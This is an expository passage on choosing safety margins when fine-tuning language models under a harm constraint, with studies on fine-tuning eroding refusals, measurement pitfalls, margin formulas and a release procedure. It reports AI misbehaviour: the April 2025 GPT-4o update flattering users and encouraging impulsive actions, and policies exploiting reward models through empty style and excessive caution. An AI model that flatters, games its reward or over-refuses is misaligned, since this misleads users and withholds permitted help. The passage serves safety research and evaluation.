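A model can also lose its margin when nobody is optimizing against a cost model. Teams often take a model that has passed a safety test and fine-tune it for a particular job without a safety constraint. Both poisoned and harmless examples can then make the model less safe. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that fine-tuning on data without harmful content can substantially weaken a model's refusals, although ordinary harmless data weakened them only modestly.

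Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, show how much the result varies. They fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks whose answers a program could check: school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions with written reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ). They then gave each model 1,840 unsafe prompts and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to judge the responses. The table shows the share of responses classified as harmful for the most accurate version of each fine-tuned model.

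| Model | Before | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

Measured harm rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in five. Most of the rises were under three percentage points, which is easy to overlook but could use up a margin of one or two points. Harm generally rose during the first one or two passes through the training data and then fell, so a team that stopped early for other reasons might release the model when it is most harmful.

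### When the safety score misleads

The two largest rises in the table, for the Qwen models on ARC, are probably weak evidence of harm. ARC teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and some fine-tuned models also answered unsafe prompts this way. Llama Guard classified many of these responses as unsafe, even though a single letter can't help anyone do something dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the classifier's results reflected a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety. Low scores may be misleading too, because a model that can no longer write useful answers can't give useful help with harmful requests either.

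They recommend reporting *perplexity* alongside every safety score. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, and a high value means the responses may be incoherent. A team can also read a sample of the responses.

Refusal rates don't reliably measure harm. After fine-tuning on general instructions, all four models complied with unsafe prompts more often than they gave harmful answers, because some of their answers were safe without being refusals. For the smallest model, the rates of compliance and harmful answers often moved in opposite directions. A team that treats refusal as safety may therefore add margin to prevent harm that isn't occurring, and cause over-refusal.

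The choice of prompts can also reverse the conclusion. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the larger Llama model looked much safer on the SORRY-Bench benchmark but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent. To find out whether fine-tuning has used up a margin, a team needs to use the same prompts, judge and sampling settings before and after, and confirm that the model still writes coherent answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

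OpenAI's account of a failed ChatGPT update shows how a deployed system can have a problem despite acceptable measurements. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

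OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in a comparison test seemed to like the model. But some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive user results, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's system prompt that night. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday, and the rollback took about 24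 hours.

The comparison test offered less independent evidence than it appeared to because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new reward used. A team makes a similar mistake when it tests a policy with the cost model it used to train that policy.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and user tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, try an early release with volunteers, improve its evaluations, and describe known limitations when it announces an update.

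This case is only partly comparable to a numerical margin that is too small. OpenAI describes no estimate of sycophancy and no limit on it, so there was no margin to enlarge. Requiring better results on the existing tests would not have helped, because none of them measured sycophancy. The case shows the danger of a missing constraint, which a margin does not address because it only covers errors in a constraint that a team already has.

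### Warning signs

Four signs suggest that a margin is becoming too small. They are listed in the order a team that regularly labels fresh responses might expect to see them, although the experiments described here did not time all four.

The most direct sign that the margin is too small is a widening gap between the cost model's judgments and fresh human labels. Small samples can hide this change or create a false alarm. If people find 2 harmful responses among 2,000 that the cost model passed, and 6 among 2,000 at the next check, a rise at least this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time even if the true rate had not changed. For a rise from 2 to 10, the chance is about 2%.

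The labels have to concern harm, not overall quality. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) explain why in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, using a model that solved mathematics problems and had to present its answers in a set format. One scorer checked only the format, but the audit measured how well it separated fully successful answers from all failures. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its result fell from 0.92 to 0.51 during training. This happened because the policy had learned the format, not because the scorer had deteriorated. Nearly all remaining failures were wrong answers in the right format, which the scorer was never meant to detect.

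A cost model would seem to fail in the same way if a team tested it on whether responses were both harmless and helpful. Retraining it because of that result could do harm. In another of their tests, on a benchmark of heart recordings, retraining the scorer on overall success increased constraint violations. Keeping genuine violations in the data prevented this.

Disagreement among cost models often means that the policy has moved to responses unlike those in their training data. Ensembles can use this disagreement to set the margin, but here it serves only as a warning. The warning works best when the models have different training data. Agreement is only weak evidence of safety, because different judges often miss the same harmful responses. Lee and colleagues therefore call for a human audit whenever a second reference judge detects a significant rise in passed harm, even if the first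 does not.

When the margin is too small, costs may bunch just under the limit. The warning sign is a growing share of individual responses that only just pass. An *average* cost at the limit is normal, since the best policy uses its whole allowance. If the scores have a correct zero point and follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a response with a cost between −1 and 0 has a 27% to 50% chance of being harmful. If 4% of all responses fall in that band, they contribute a harm rate of 1.1% to 2%, which would exceed a 1% limit even though the cost model flags none of them. Bunching doesn't reveal harmful responses that the cost model confidently scores as safe, because their costs are far below the limit.

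The last sign that the margin is too small is rapid drift from the reference model. Once a policy has reached its limit, it may need increasingly unusual responses to gain more reward. The team should compare the drift with earlier runs of the same method, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar amount of optimization. Slow drift does not prove that the model is safe, because raising one harmful style of answer from 0.1% to 2% of responses can add as little as 0.04 to the KL divergence.

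Checking for unusual responses can reveal more than measuring average drift. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared responses inside a specially trained reward model and found that those exploiting the reward lay far from the reference model's. They flag a response if fewer than 1% of reference responses would lie farther away, assuming the distances follow a standard statistical distribution. A flagged share well above 1% is a reason to stop and investigate. The exploitation they found included excessive caution as well as empty imitation of style, so people still have to read the flagged responses to learn whether the margin is too small or too large.

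## Choosing the size of the margin

A team still has to choose the size of the margin, and the four families of methods give different sizes. The table applies them to the running example, in which 18 of 3,000 responses were harmful and the limit is 1%. The failure probability $\delta$ is 5% for the methods that use one.

| Method | Guarantee | What varies by chance | Errors covered | Data needed | 18 harmful in 3,000 |
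|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bound in a final test | A model over the limit passes with probability at most $\delta$ | The test prompts and responses | Sampling error, selection effect, and model error if people do the labelling | Labelled responses to fresh prompts | Pass (at most 20 allowed) |
| Chance constraint on a training sample | The model that training returns meets the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$ | The training sample | Sampling error, and the selection effect among a limited number of candidates | More examples than is practical for a neural network | Fail with 1,000 candidates (at most 10 allowed) |
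| Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning | With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that satisfies the padded constraint meets the limit | The labels that trained the cost model | Model error from scarce labels, and the selection effect | Labels, and a measure of how well they cover each response | The count alone gives no answer |
| Conformal risk control | The expected harm rate is at most 1% | The calibration set and the next response | Sampling error on average, and model error if people do the labelling | Labelled responses from the finished system | Pass (at most 29 allowed) |

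None of these guarantees covers a change in prompts.

The maximum counts of 10, 20 and 29 are all correct because each comes with a different guarantee. The maximum of 20 applies to one model chosen beforehand, while the maximum of 10 accounts for the effect of selecting among 1,000 candidates. The maximum of 29 comes from conformal risk control, which limits only an average over calibration sets. *Conformal Policy Control* describes such an average as natural for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about a single response to a prompt.

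For a single release of a language model, the exact bound on fresh human labels is the best default. It needs the fewest assumptions and works however the team trained the model. The other methods can help produce a model that passes.

### Setting the margin from the costs of two mistakes

The bound still depends on $\delta$, and there is no statistical reason to set it at 5%. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) proves that, for an algorithm that learns by acting, a larger margin reduces violations but increases the reward lost. To choose a margin, a team has to weigh the harm from violations against the lost reward.

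The calculation below does this for a simple case. It is an illustration, not a published result about fine-tuning. Suppose that breaking the limit costs the team $C$, and that each unit of margin costs $c$ in lost helpfulness. (Here $C$ is a loss to the team, not a cost-model score.) The error in the estimate is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$. Training brings the estimated cost to exactly $m$ below the limit, so the true cost breaks the limit if the error is larger than $m$. The expected loss is

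$$c\,m+C\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. At the best margin, one more unit costs as much as it saves:

$$c=\frac{C}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-m^2/(2s^2)}$$

Solving for $m$ gives

$$m=s\sqrt{2\ln\frac{C}{c\,s\sqrt{2\pi}}}$$

The loss falls as the margin grows towards this value and rises beyond it. If $C/c$ is less than about $2.5s$, the formula has no solution and the loss increases with the margin, so the best margin is zero.

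Warehouse managers face the same problem when they decide how much spare stock to hold. Caplice's lecture slides *Inventory Management* (2006) give the same formula for a firm that pays a fixed cost each time it runs out of stock. When the formula has no solution, Caplice tells managers to use the lowest safety factor they allow.

The ratio $C/c$ is the number of units of margin worth giving up to avoid a certain violation.

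| $s$ | $C/c$ | Best margin | Chance of a violation | Expected loss, in units of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.1% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.15% | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.07% | 0.9 |

Treating a violation as ten times as bad raises the margin by only half, because the margin depends on the ratio through the square root of a logarithm. Halving the error at the higher ratio cuts the margin almost in half.

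An accurate estimate of the constraint is therefore often more important than an exact weight on harm. Suppose the true ratio is 100 and $s$ is 0.5. A team that used a ratio of 50 would lose only about 3% more than necessary. Using 1,000 would increase the loss by 13% and using 10 would increase it by 90%, so a team that is unsure should guess high. Halving the estimation error reduces the expected loss by 47%, about as much as correcting a tenfold underestimate of the ratio.

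The formula applies only if the limit is binding and the errors are centred on zero. A team that knows its cost model misses 40% of harmful responses has to correct for that before calculating a margin. Because of the selection effect, the team also has to measure $s$ on models that training has optimized. And $c$ is constant only over a small range, since it can rise but never falls as the margin grows. If $c$ rises steeply, the formula gives too large a margin.

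A fixed loss per violation is also a strong assumption. If the loss instead grows in proportion to how far the true cost exceeds the limit, the best margin is a quantile of the error. When a unit of excess adds 100 times as much loss as a unit of margin, the team should accept a 1% chance of a violation, which requires a margin of $2.33s$, or about 1.2 for $s=0.5$. Caplice's slides also include this rule, which doesn't require a normal distribution but does require the team to know the quantile.

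### Harms that are hard to price

Some harms are so grave that any finite value assigned to them seems arbitrary. For the gravest harms, the assumed shape of the error distribution matters far more than anything the team has measured. Under the formula, raising $C/c$ from 100 to a million increases the margin from 1.5 to only 2.6. But 2.6 is more than five standard deviations, and no team has enough data to know how often errors that large occur. If the team knows only the standard deviation, it can use Cantelli's inequality to bound the chance of a violation. The margin that minimizes the worst-case loss is then about 3.6 for a ratio of 100 and about 79 for a ratio of a million.

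*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that normal distributions underestimate the risk of extreme costs, and it trains policies with Cantelli's inequality instead. In simulated tasks with a 2% tolerance, 82 of 90 runs ended with violation rates below the tolerance. The rates were typically well below 2%, with some loss of reward. That loss is reasonable at 2%, but at much lower tolerances the inequality would rule out nearly every usable policy.

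Irreversible harm is a reason for extra caution even when it seems unlikely. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend larger margins for more consequential and irreversible harms. Some regulators already treat one large accident as worse than several small ones that kill as many people in total. The Dutch nuclear threshold, for example, requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely.

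Teams also notice refusals more easily than serious harms. Users complain about refusals every day, so a team can estimate $c$ quite well. A serious harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses has a 74% chance of not appearing in a test with 3,000 prompts. After a year without a known incident, the margin may look wasteful even if it is the right size. A team that weighs the two mistakes by its own experience will therefore tend to shrink the margin until an incident occurs.

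The two kinds of error can also harm different people. The developer loses customers when a model refuses harmless requests, but someone defrauded with the model's help may never have used it. If the developer counts only its own losses, it will set $C$ too low. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set thresholds for harm to outsiders. Until regulators do, a team should at least count that harm when it sets $C$. It should also count the harm over-refusal does to users, such as someone who needs medical information and has nowhere else to ask.

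### Fixing a tolerance or weighing costs

A team that fixes its tolerance and failure probability in advance doesn't have to put a value on every harm, and it has less room to rationalize. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable after seeing the estimate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar point about the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for the most advanced AI models, which lets developers choose their own criteria but requires them to do so before deciding whether to deploy.

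The code's text, available as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, explicitly requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about the risks, their assessment and the safeguards. For example, a model may become more capable after the assessment, evaluations may fail to bring out its full abilities, and people may get around the safeguards. These uncertainties are much broader than sampling error, and no formula in the table would produce a margin that covers them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers often leave such margins out. They also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions with high uncertainty and unquantifiable harms.

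But a fixed tolerance implies a judgment about how bad a violation is compared with extra margin. MIT lecture notes show this for a seller who has to order stock before knowing the demand. At the best order, the chance of running out depends only on the cost of being one unit short and the cost of having one unit left over. A 5% chance is right if being one unit short costs 19 times as much as having one left over. In the fixed-cost formula above, with $s=0.5$, a 5% failure probability implies that a violation is only as bad as about 5 units of extra margin. Few teams that choose 5% by convention have checked whether they agree. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) derives a similar link more generally, showing that the best way to meet a required average level of safety is to trade each decision's cost against a reward proportional to the safety it provides.

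A strict threshold can also distort the estimates. If a model fails at 1.01% and passes at 0.99%, someone who wants to release it has a reason to argue about borderline labels. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds create an incentive for artificially low estimates, and suggest using more assessors from outside the company. For fine-tuning, an easy precaution is to hide from the labellers which model wrote each response.

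The best compromise is to consider the model's benefits when setting the tolerance, but not when applying it, so that the team doesn't reopen the question each time a promising model fails. British nuclear regulators similarly consider costs within fixed limits. According to Koessler and colleagues, they treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Risks in a middle range must usually be reduced until the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Selected-Risk Calibration, the method that Thind and colleagues propose, also combines a fixed limit with a comparison of costs. It returns the lowest-cost margin that passes the test, or none if they all fail.

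### A decision procedure

After the team fixes the rules for its final test and chooses a fallback model, it labels the new model's responses and calculates the upper bound.

1. **If the bound is at or below the limit, release the model and keep checking it.** *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) describes a control system for antibody production that monitored the average cost of violations over 48 samples. It learned a new margin when that average moved more than 10% from its expected value. After the uncertainties changed, the margin fell from 0.026 to 0.021. A language model needs much larger samples, because at a harm rate of 1%, 48 responses have a 62% chance of containing no harm at all.

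2. **If the estimate is below the limit but the bound is above it, collect more labels.** Suppose the team planned two tests with a failure probability of 2.5% each, and the first found 24 harmful responses in 3,000, or 0.8%. If that is the true rate, the second test would need about 10,000 fresh responses for an even chance of passing. Labels are worth buying if they cost less than the helpfulness the team would lose by training a safer model.

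3. **If the estimate is above the limit, look at how the cost model scored the harmful responses.** If most of them scored only just below the training limit, widen the training margin and retrain. A small change will catch them without affecting most harmless responses. The retrained model then needs fresh test prompts.

4. **If the harmful responses scored as low as ordinary safe ones, improve the cost model.** No usable margin can separate the two groups. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves a related result for a system that penalizes suspicious actions and has a safe default. If no action is more than $B$ better than the default, and every harmful action has a suspicion score of at least $\kappa$, a penalty weight of $B/\kappa$ prevents all harm. Doubling $\kappa$ halves the weight needed. If a harmful action scores zero and is more useful than the default,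 no weight can stop it.

5. **If no attempts are left, keep the old model, provided that it passes the same test.** Merely being no worse than its predecessor is not enough. Ziosi and colleagues warn that comparisons with a shifting baseline can hide a gradual rise in absolute risk. If each release may add 0.2 percentage points to the previous model's harm rate, five releases add a full point. If the old model fails too, the team has to restrict its use or withdraw it.

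Whether to collect more labels or improve the cost model also depends on which error is larger. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 for sampling error and 0.4 for model error. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the total standard deviation is 0.5 and the best margin at $C/c=100$ is 1.5. Scoring four times as many responses would halve the sampling error and reduce the margin to 1.3. Halving the model error instead would reduce it to 1.1, which is lower than the 1.2 needed even with unlimited scored responses.
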